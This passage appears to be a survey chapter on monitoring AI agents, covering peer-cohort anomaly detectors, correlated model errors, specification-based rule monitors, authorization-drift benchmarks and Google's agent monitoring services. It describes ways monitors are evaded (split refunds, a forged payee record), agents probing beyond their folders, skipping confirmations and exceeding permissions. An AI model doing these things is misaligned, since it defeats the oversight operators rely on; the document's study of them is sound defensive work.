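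Comparing an agent with its peers doesn't reveal a fault that affects every agent, as the last row of the table shows. The monitor should therefore also track the cohort's median change, with a separate alarm. That alarm would go off both on the holiday and after the faulty update, so someone would have to check the calendar, the recent updates or the specification to find out which had set it off.

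### MAADBench

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of anomaly detectors on groups of agents. Its agents solve computer-generated escape rooms. In one published example, an observer agent picks the real clue from among decoys. The clue contains two short programs, and a second agent works out the number they produce. The observer then finds the right instrument, a thermometer, and a third agent adds the number to the thermometer's reading. The hardest rooms also have a planner, which must solve four puzzles in an order that leaves none of them permanently locked.

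The program that generates a room also generates the right answers, so it can mark every action as correct or failed without human labelling. Ma and colleagues ran five language models through 200 rooms, with and without tools and at several temperatures, and collected 5,200 traces. They tested detectors on the traces recorded at temperature 0, which contain 17,180 actions, 19.68% of which failed. These failed actions are the anomalies in MAADBench. They are honest mistakes, so the benchmark does not test whether detectors can find attacks or deliberate misconduct.

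The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the actions to training and tested 25 methods on the rest. The table shows each method's AUROC (guessing gives about 0.5) and whether it was significantly better than a random baseline. The last column shows the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for each of the seven kinds of action, such as choosing a clue or converting units.

| Method | Where "normal" comes from | AUROC | Beat guessing? | Average within kinds of action |
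|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Unlabelled actions from many runs | 0.543 | Yes | 0.53 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Same | 0.488 | No | 0.55 |
| Local outlier factor | Same | 0.378 | No | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, four sizes, no examples | Written description of the task and of anomalies | 0.542–0.596 | Yes | 0.47–0.64 |
| Autoencoder | Correct actions from past runs | 0.511 | No | 0.59 |
| DeepSVDD | Same | 0.592 | Yes | 0.53 |
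| One-class SVM | Same | 0.600 | Yes | 0.61 |
| DOMINANT | Same | 0.702 | Yes | 0.45 |
| TAM | Trained on correct past actions, then compares neighbours in the same run | 0.423 | No | 0.44 |
| BlindGuard | Trained on correct past actions, then compares agents in the same run | 0.415 | No | 0.47 |
| GGAD | Past actions, with a few labelled failures | 0.516 | No | 0.51 |
| DeepSAD, DevNet, G-Safeguard | Same | 0.788–0.803 | Yes | 0.65–0.69 |
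| Gemma 4, four sizes, with examples | Written description, three correct and three failed examples | 0.571–0.628 | Yes | 0.51–0.71 |
| SVM, random forest, XGBoost, G-Safeguard | Past actions, all labelled correct or failed | 0.796–0.878 | Yes | 0.70–0.78 |

Nineteen methods beat guessing and six did not. Two of the six, BlindGuard and local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours, did clearly worse than guessing. Their p-values were therefore 1.000 in a one-sided test of whether a method was better than guessing. They also failed to beat guessing on the other three measures that Ma and colleagues report, while the k-nearest-neighbours method and the autoencoder beat it on some of those.

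An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank correct actions as more unusual than failed ones. The last column suggests why this happened with local outlier factor. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.71 within every kind of action, but only 0.378 when all kinds were pooled. The pooled figure also compares failed actions of one kind with correct actions of another, and those comparisons must have lowered it. The method evidently gave high anomaly scores to kinds of action that seldom fail, so its cohort was in effect too broad.

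The same comparison weakens DOMINANT's result, an AUROC of 0.702, which is the best of any method that used neither labelled failures nor a language model. Its AUROC never exceeded 0.59 within a single kind of action, so the 0.702 must come largely from separating kinds of action that often fail from kinds that rarely do. An operator could get that information from a table of failure rates. No method without labelled failures averaged more than 0.64 within kinds of action.

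The trained methods may have had an advantage in testing that they would lack in use, because Ma and colleagues split the data by action rather than by run. A detector could therefore train on some actions from a run and be tested on others from the same run. For many of the methods, the description of each action also included the text of all earlier actions in the run.

None of the 25 methods compared an agent with many others doing the same job, as the refund shop does. TAM and BlindGuard come closest because they compare agents within one run, but those agents have different roles, so an observer's output should differ from a planner's even when both are correct.

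BlindGuard did much better in its original tests. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, designed it to find hijacked agents in a group that exchanges messages. It turns each agent's response into a vector and combines this with the vectors of its neighbours and of the whole group. During training it sees only normal runs, and it learns to separate normal responses from copies with random noise added. In use, an agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to the other agents, with the sign reversed:

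score of agent i = −(1/N) × sum of the similarities between agent i and each agent j.

With three hijacked agents in every test, BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the attack and on which agents could message which others. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, scored at least 0.94. But when Miao and colleagues trained both methods on one type of attack setting and tested them on another, BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 and G-Safeguard only 0.60 to 0.64.

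The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, the agents worked on the same question, so an agent that argued for a planted answer differed from the rest. In the escape rooms, the agents did different jobs, and a wrong number looked much like a right one. Similarity to other agents is therefore useful evidence only when correct agents should resemble each other and bad agents should differ from them.

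### Peer scores and correct answers

Agents can also judge each other's work directly. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and excluded each model's scores for its own answers, which left 55,440 scores.

To test whether the scores track correctness, Margalit and colleagues repeated the procedure on two benchmarks with known answers. A model's average peer score correlated with its accuracy at 0.904 on 264 questions about common misconceptions and at 0.873 on 611 school mathematics problems. The models' scores for themselves correlated much less strongly with accuracy, at 0.538 on the first benchmark. Because only 12 models were tested, the true value of the 0.904 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from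 about 0.69 to 0.97.

These correlations are for each model's average over hundreds of answers, and the evidence is weaker for individual answers. One of the researchers rated 540 answers to the models' own questions, and the ratings correlated with the peer scores at only 0.520. A monitor could therefore use peer scores to find an agent that has been performing badly for weeks, but should rely on them less to judge a single refund.

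The judges also shared some weaknesses. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, and the answer in the first position gained 0.39 points when the order was fixed. Eleven of the answers that the human rater marked down had accepted a false claim about a conference. Margalit and colleagues warn that a cohort can agree because its members share training data or preferences.

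### Following a cohort over time

Epidemiologists have long used cohorts to study behaviour that they cannot assign, such as smoking. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply the method to AI agents. They give many agents the same sequence of tasks, record what each chooses to do, and count an agent's age in completed tasks. The design can estimate three things:

- which behaviours go with a higher risk of a bad outcome
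- how many bad outcomes would disappear without the behaviour, if it is really the cause
- how behaviour changes as agents complete more work

In a safety study by Jiang and Colditz, 200 agents built on nine models each completed 18 tasks. The study recorded two behaviours: curiosity, which meant opening a file in the agent's folder that the task did not need, and probing, which meant going beyond the folder. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high after curiosity earlier in the same task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing it would avoid about 25% of probing, but the interval runs from 5% to 38%. Unmeasured differences between agents could also explain the association.

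Agents showed curiosity in 32% of their first six tasks but only 19% of their last twelve, while the rate of probing stayed at 17–19%. A monitor should therefore compare a new agent with others at the same stage. Opening unneeded files may be typical of agents on their third task but unusual by their fifteenth.

The probing was concentrated in 72 of the 200 agents, which probed in about half of their tasks on average. Judged by its own history, such an agent is behaving normally when it probes. Most of the cohort never probed, so the agent would stand out in a comparison with all its peers. But if most of the 72 ran on a few of the nine models, comparing each agent only with others on the same model would make the probing look normal again.

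The design estimates rates and associations for a population, but it does not determine whether an individual agent is anomalous. The figures come from a test environment, and Jiang and Colditz caution that deployed agents may behave differently.

### Errors that peers share

Agents built on one model share weights and training, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. In the escape rooms, an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 picked the right clue only 46.2% of the time, while the other four models did so at least 97% of the time. If every agent in a group ran on DeepSeek-R1, most would choose the wrong clue, and an agent that chose correctly would deviate from the majority.

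Copies of one model do not behave identically. In a second study by Jiang and Colditz, 106 agents analysed data, and 30% of their answers were wrong or missing. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 42%. The gap implies an error correlation of roughly 0.55, although part of that correlation arises because some tasks were hard for every model.

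*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a much higher correlation. It asked 15 models to estimate quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the size of the group and r the average correlation. At r = 0.906, 20 peers are worth 1.1 independent ones. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the limit for an infinitely large group is 1/r, which is also 1.1.

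### Do mixed cohorts help?

Building the cohort from different models helps only slightly. In the estimation study, the correlation between different models was 0.591, so 20 peers on 20 different models would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent peers. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

Other measurements show that different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single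 model was right on 90.5%. A monitor that treated the majority answer as normal would therefore have flagged some of the best model's correct answers as anomalous.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with two of three Claude models significantly more often than expected by chance. The result for the third was in the same direction but not significant.

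Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the value of mixing model families more directly. They measured false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

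The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and mixing families can reduce only the second. For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time by chance. A correlation of 0.36 raises that overlap to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations, within and between families, across 15 open models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. The rate of false agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them. With a second type of probe, it rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% between them. Choosing more accurate models would therefore probably help more than choosing models from different companies.

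Choosing models that differ from one another gives better results. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how well their responses compressed together. Responses with more shared structure compress better. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The study did not test agents that use tools.

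These studies measured long-standing errors in answers to questions, not the effects of a sudden change in one model, which is where a mixed cohort should help most. Suppose the shop runs its 21 refund agents on three models, with seven agents on each, and a faulty update to one model raises its agents to 90 refunds a day. Each faulty agent then has six faulty peers and 14 working ones. By the same calculation as before, its median-based score is about 4, and the monitor raises an alarm. With only two models, about half of each agent's peers would be faulty, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

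Mixing models widens the spread between peers, because the models' normal behaviour differs. Subtracting the cohort's change reduces this problem by first comparing each agent with its own baseline, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models have always made. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no correct answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the check could prove without labels that at least 11% were false. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

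## Experiments that check behaviour against a specification

A written specification can catch even a fault that every agent shares, because it does not depend on how any agent behaves. Ko (1995) used this idea in computer security. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* describes a monitor for Unix programs that run with special rights. Existing misuse detectors could find an attack only if the vulnerability behind it was already known. Ko instead specified what each program was supposed to do, based on its function and the system's security policy, and the monitor reported anything else. The prototype detected several known attacks immediately. An AI agent is harder to specify than a Unix program with one narrow function, because it takes requests in ordinary language and can carry them out in many ways.

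### Forms of specification

The simplest specification is a permission list of the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may pass to them. Progent, which restricts agents this way, checks each call against the list separately. A list can limit refunds to $200, but it cannot allow a larger refund only if someone approved it earlier.

A sequence rule can express that condition because it covers the order of events. People usually write such rules, but TraceAegis and AgentGuardian, described earlier, learn theirs from past runs.

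The third form is a policy in ordinary language, which a second language model reads and applies. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the verifier model receives the policy, tool descriptions, a graph of the permitted workflow and the conversation so far. It checks the run before the agent answers each user message, and again if the agent tries to change data without authorisation. Google's monitor for deployed agents also compares an agent's behaviour with its role and instructions. Such a policy can cover things that are hard to express as rules about tool calls, such as whether a reply is misleading, but the result depends on how the model interprets the text.

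### Checking a refund rule step by step

The shop requires approval before any refund above $200. To turn this into a sequence rule, let refund(o, a) mean that the agent refunds amount a on order o, and let approved(o) mean that a person approves a refund on that order. The rule is then

□ ∀o, a: (refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200) → ◆ approved(o).

Here □ means "at every step", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ◆ means "at some earlier step". The table applies the rule to a four-step trace.

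| Step | Event | Refund above $200? | Earlier approval for the same order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up order 1001, worth $250 | No | Not needed | Pass |
| 2 | Supervisor approves a refund on order 1002 | No | Not needed | Pass |
| 3 | Agent refunds $250 on order 1001 | Yes | No | **Violation** |
| 4 | Supervisor approves a refund on order 1001 | No | Not needed | Pass |

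Small changes to the rule would let this trace pass. If the rule accepted any earlier approval, the approval at step 2 would cover the refund, even though it is for a different order. If the rule only required order 1001 to have an approval by the end of the trace, the approval at step 4 would satisfy it. A monitor that applies the full rule before the refund takes effect can block step 3.

An agent could still get around the rule by issuing two refunds of $125 on the same order. Preventing this requires a rule about the total refunded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that basic temporal logic cannot add up numbers, so rules about totals or rates over a period need a richer language.

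Someone also has to translate the organisation's policy into such formulas. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the rules, then checked them against the policy clause by clause. One of their airline rules, which has the same form as the refund rule, lets an agent cancel a reservation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of that reservation.

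No run broke any of the formal rules across 207 tasks and four models, because the monitor blocks every call that would break one. This result therefore does not show that the rules captured the whole policy. Blocking can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, so He and colleagues gave each agent a plan they had checked against the rules in advance. Agents then completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative.

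### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a few general rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They used two main collections. AgentDojo contains runs in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step.

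The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They then replayed the recorded calls through a monitor without running any agent, so they tested every version of the rules on the same behaviour. This method cannot show how an agent would react to being blocked.

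The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. On banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because harmless banking tasks involve payments too.

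The rules performed poorly on harmless runs mainly because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so every risky action broke a rule. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of risky keywords would have given the same results. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which users reply throughout the conversation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained permission before the agent changed any data. The five rules could work properly on such runs, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test them on.

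Where the recordings did contain useful history, a more specific rule worked better. It flagged only transfers to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data, rather than every bank transfer. This cut flagged harmless banking runs from 11 to 6 out of 25, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

However, an attacker can falsify that history. When the researchers inserted one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, 94% of the 403 flagged banking attacks passed the check. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the altered attacks then passed, and the monitor flagged no additional harmless runs. The fix would not help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

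The study found that the quality of the trace matters as much as the rule language. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval number, the source of the data and the state before and after the action. The software that runs the agent already has this information when it makes each call, so recording it should add little overhead.

Even with better traces, the five rules would miss some harm. On a third collection, R-Judge, they caught only 23.6% of unsafe runs and flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe runs involved harmful content, such as bad advice or private information in a message, which cannot be detected from the order of tool calls.

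### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a sequence-rule monitor with simpler rule systems and a model judge. Its monitor checks agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A language model translates a skill's written instructions into formal rules, and a logic solver then decides whether the agent's trace breaks them.

Several of VIGIL's rule types can require one step before another, require a later response to a step, or forbid an action until something else has happened. They can also require two steps to concern the same item. In one example, an agent processing video from a car's camera estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and validates the final output. The instructions also require it to validate the estimate before using it, which it never does. Each call looks correct by itself,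 but VIGIL flags the step that uses the unchecked estimate.

The main test had 152 runs by real agents, 72 of which broke a rule. The last column gives an estimate of how many alarms would be correct if only 1% of runs broke a rule.

| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 | Correct alarms at 1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 9% |
| Model judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 | 10% |
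| Progent | 40 | 47 | 1% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 3% |

VIGIL caught far more violations than the model judge, but its alarms would be no more reliable than the judge's in a deployment where violations are rare. Progent raised many false alarms because its permission lists left out legitimate commands. AgentSpec checks one proposed action at a time and missed violations that depended on earlier steps. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the judge had nearly equal F1 scores of 94.2% and 94.1%.

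The main test favours rule systems in one respect, because Li and colleagues looked for runs in which a skill's instructions stated an enforceable policy. The results therefore do not measure how often agents do harm that no instruction covers.

VIGIL's mistakes had two main causes. In one missed violation, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check, but the trace contained only the call that started the script. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out "bulk" when it wrote the formal rule, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

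### A limit on fixed sets of rules

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, proves a limit on how many attacks a fixed set of rules can catch. Suppose each rule detects one attack pattern, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of attacks that follow the most common pattern, the second most common, and so on. A monitor with n rules can then catch at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

In a test on eight models, the same set of rules caught 75% of attacks on one model and only 6% on another. Zhang attributes the difference to how varied the attacks were. A single rule can catch 90% of attacks if 90% follow one pattern, but eight rules can catch at most 8% of attacks spread evenly over 100 patterns. However, the patterns in the test came from attacks that the monitor had missed, so the test supports this explanation less strongly than the correlation suggests.

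The proof depends on each rule detecting only one pattern. This holds for rules that describe a known attack, such as "a balance check followed by a transfer", but not for the refund rule, which catches every unapproved refund above $200, whatever steps led to it. The limit is therefore a good reason to write rules about what must be true before a risky action, rather than list known attacks.

### Missing and conflicting rules

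Even a general rule doesn't help in a situation its author did not foresee. In the STAC replay, 136 chains ended in actions, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar, that fell outside the five risky kinds. Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used skills published by companies. It raised 44 alarms, 34 of them for real violations. One set of NVIDIA skills put no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting a failing job to expensive processors. In a Cloudflare set, an example broke the set's own rule on handling secrets such as passwords.

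A monitor cannot find a missing rule by checking the existing ones. In a set of software-testing skills from the security company Trail of Bits, two tools needed their memory limits turned off when used with a third, but no instruction stated this for the whole set. Li and colleagues took the rule from the third tool's documentation and gave it to VIGIL, which could then find the violation.

AI companies' specifications for their own models have similar gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as doing what the user asks and protecting the user's business. They then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. All five models failed the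 check on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least.

When five very different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. In one case, helping with a possibly dangerous request conflicted with the safety rules, while refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions. Zhang and colleagues report thousands of such contradictions or ambiguities. They designed the requests to be difficult, so this count does not measure how often ordinary users run into such problems.

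### Ambiguous and outdated wording

A complete rule can still be unclear. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge 5,000 answers against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One answer explained in general terms how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 classed it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

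Such disagreement can help an operator find unclear passages. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which models from different companies apply the same policy to real conversations. When they disagree, a model traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts a clearer version, which a person accepts or rejects.

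Some problems appear only when an agent tries to follow the instructions. *No Attack Required* (2026) found that a language model often could not spot such problems by reading the text. For example, a skill may ask for a typed "yes" before a risky command. This safeguard works for people, but an agent running without a keyboard sends an empty answer, the command fails, and the agent adds an option that skips the confirmation.

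Rules also become outdated. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say that OpenAI revises the Model Spec as new cases appear. A monitor that still uses last year's version will flag behaviour that is now correct and accept behaviour that is now forbidden. *PolicyBank* (2026) studies the gap between a written policy and what an organisation really requires, using customer-service tasks whose expected answers conflict with the policy text. In one task, the expected answer allows an agent to cancel insured flights for reasons other than health or weather. An agent that followed the text exactly would fail such a task, and a monitor that used the text to judge the agent would also be wrong.

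### When evaluators disagree

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how well models can judge compliance with an ordinary-language policy. Agents handled airline and retail requests in tau2-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Im compared four ways to evaluate them:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct result.
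- A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- A second judge also reads the company's policy.
- A simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The first judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same answer twice in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Two people then labelled 120 conversations, and Im tested stronger judges on the same set. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the policy.

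| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, out of 11 | All wrong decisions about changes caught, out of 53 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6–9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 6–9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The weaker judge missed almost every forbidden change even when it had the policy. The stronger judge caught all of them when it had the policy, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures. Giving a model the specification is therefore not enough to make it a reliable monitor.

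The simple rule's score of 11 out of 11 is less impressive than it looks because the study counts a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, which is exactly what the rule checks. The rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, mostly because the agent made a change that the task called for but got the content or timing wrong. The rule also depends on the benchmark's answer to whether each task requires a change. A monitor at the refund shop would rarely have that answer in advance, since deciding whether a customer should get a refund is most of the work.

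People found policy compliance hard to judge too. The two annotators initially agreed on it in 65% of conversations. After they settled on a clearer definition and judged again, agreement rose only to 74%, and much of that would be expected by chance. None of the four evaluators matched the final human labels on policy compliance better than a rule that calls every conversation compliant.

Im also tested checks that could stop an agent before it changed any data. Without them, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the checks did not reduce this rate significantly. In one case, a check applied a correct rule but rejected a valid change to an order five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status began at character 950 of a tool's response, but the check received only the first 800 characters.

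### Authorization drift

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within the limits of a task when no attacker is involved. They use "authorization drift" to mean that an agent goes beyond its permission during a task because doing so seems useful. This can happen in a single run, so the term does not imply a lasting change in behaviour. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

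The benchmark has 648 tasks and four kinds of boundary, which limit the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long the agent may keep working on it. Each task offers a tempting shortcut outside the boundary but is meant to be solvable without the shortcut. The researchers listed the forbidden calls for each task in advance, and a run counts as drifting if it contains at least one of them.

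| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Among the 13 models tested, those that completed more tasks generally drifted more often. Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted but completed few tasks. The most common violation was reading too much data, usually early in the run. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without drift, so drift was seldom necessary.

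These rates do not measure how often agents exceed their permission in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden shortcut. They also reviewed 20 tasks by hand and found that only 70% had a workable path within the boundary.

Still, the results illustrate how a specification can catch behaviour that the other references miss. Reading unnecessary records may be normal for an agent and its peers, but a rule limiting the refund agent to the records of the customer it is serving would catch the first violation. But someone has to write that rule. The benchmark's boundaries come partly from unwritten professional norms, which its creators had to turn into lists of forbidden calls for every task.

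### How a written rule can change

The main advantage of a specification against slow change and poisoning is that neither alters the rule. The refund agent's limit stays at 100 refunds a day even if it issues 99 every day, whereas a rolling baseline would adapt to that behaviour. An attacker may still be able to falsify the evidence that a rule uses, as the poisoned payee records show.

People can loosen the specification, however, and frequent false alarms give them a reason to. If staff raised the refund limit each time an agent reached it, the limit would depend on the agent's behaviour. Unlike the automatic changes in a moving average, each increase would be a decision that the shop could record, review and reverse.

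*PolicyBank* aims to correct an agent's understanding of a policy after failures, which is useful if the written policy is wrong. But if a monitor used the corrected version without human approval, misleading feedback could gradually change what the monitor accepts, weakening the protection that a fixed specification provides.

Two models can apply the same ordinary-language policy differently. In Im's test, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same conversations against the same policy, but one marked none of the 55 correct conversations as failures and the other marked 40. An operator who replaces the model that reads the policy should therefore retest the monitor, as they would after rewriting the policy.

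## Deployed monitors and proposed designs

Several monitors for AI agents combine these references. Google has an anomaly detector in private preview, which customers must apply to use, and separate tools that enforce rules. Amazon sells a general-purpose anomaly detector and publishes guidance on using it for agents. Two proposed designs, Agent Event Behaviour Analysis and MI9, go further in deciding when a baseline may change, but neither comes with results from a working deployment.

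### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's service, Agent Anomaly Detection, covers agents that run on the company's own platform. It reads their logs and traces, including the prompts and responses, while the agents carry on working. Google Cloud describes three layers of analysis:

1. Small statistical and machine-learning models scan the traffic and flag unusual sessions.
2. A slower analysis by a language model examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in plain language.
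3. A detailed analysis inspects individual tool calls, including their parameters and the state of the run.

The statistical layer needs a baseline, while the language model can also use a specification, namely the agent's role and instructions.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The run may contain no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual.

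The tool calls alone can't establish whether the pattern is also harmful, because an employee doing the annual stocktake and a competitor copying the catalogue could produce the same trace. The language model can look for a reason in the conversation, but if the user gives a false one, the model would need to know who the user is and what they are allowed to see. A written limit on how much of the catalogue each type of user may retrieve would settle this more directly.

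### What the first layer discards

Google Cloud's overview says that the first layer serves to "down-sample baseline traffic" and that the second evaluates flagged sessions. A session that looks statistically ordinary therefore appears to get no further analysis. If the first layer flags a share d₁ of bad sessions, and the language model recognises a share d₂ of those, the system catches

d₁ × d₂

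of all bad sessions. With a first layer that flags 60% and a model that recognises 90%, the result is 54%, and even a perfect model could not raise it above 60%.

At the refund shop, the unapproved $250 refund might never reach the language model, because the agent used its normal tools in their normal order on a day with a normal number of refunds. A model given the shop's policy could detect the missing approval, but only if the statistical layer had flagged the session for another reason. Checking against the specification could therefore catch only violations that also look unusual.

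The slow climb, by contrast, is hard to detect because it consists of many ordinary sessions. The first layer also looks for trends, but the overview does not describe the baseline, such as what period it covers, how often it changes or whether it includes other agents. Readers therefore cannot calculate how slow a climb would have to be to go undetected.

An operator could estimate how many bad sessions the first layer misses by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the language model. This works poorly when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose the shop has one bad session a day among 10,000, and the first layer misses 40% of bad sessions. Reviewing 1% of the unflagged sessions would turn up a missed one about every 250 days. Planting known bad sessions gives an estimate much sooner, but only for the kinds of bad behaviour the testers think of.

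Google has run a test of this sort on one detector. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, describes the detector, an addition that looks for sessions that waste tokens, the small pieces of text that AI providers often charge for. A high token count alone does not show waste, because a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts also uses many tokens. The detector first looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next. Gemini, Google's language model, then reads the whole exchange to assess whether the work is legitimate.

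In simulated reviews of legal documents, the new detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. These appear to be the only detection figures Google has released for the service. They suggest that the general detectors can miss most of a particular kind of misuse until someone builds a detector for it, but they do not show whether the statistical layer or the language model missed the remaining 24%.

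The result on false alarms is hard to interpret without the number of legitimate sessions in the test. If there were 100 such sessions and none caused a new alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A shop with 10,000 sessions a day could then get up to about 300 extra false alarms a day.

The detector also runs about two minutes behind the conversation. That is soon enough to stop an agent that wastes tokens for an hour, but too late to stop a single payment.

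### Checking calls before they run

Google offers a separate tool, also in preview, for blocking individual actions. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a language model that judges every tool call an agent proposes before the call runs. The call must match what the user asked for and comply with rules that the company's staff write in ordinary language. If the call fails either test, the system replaces it with a denial message.

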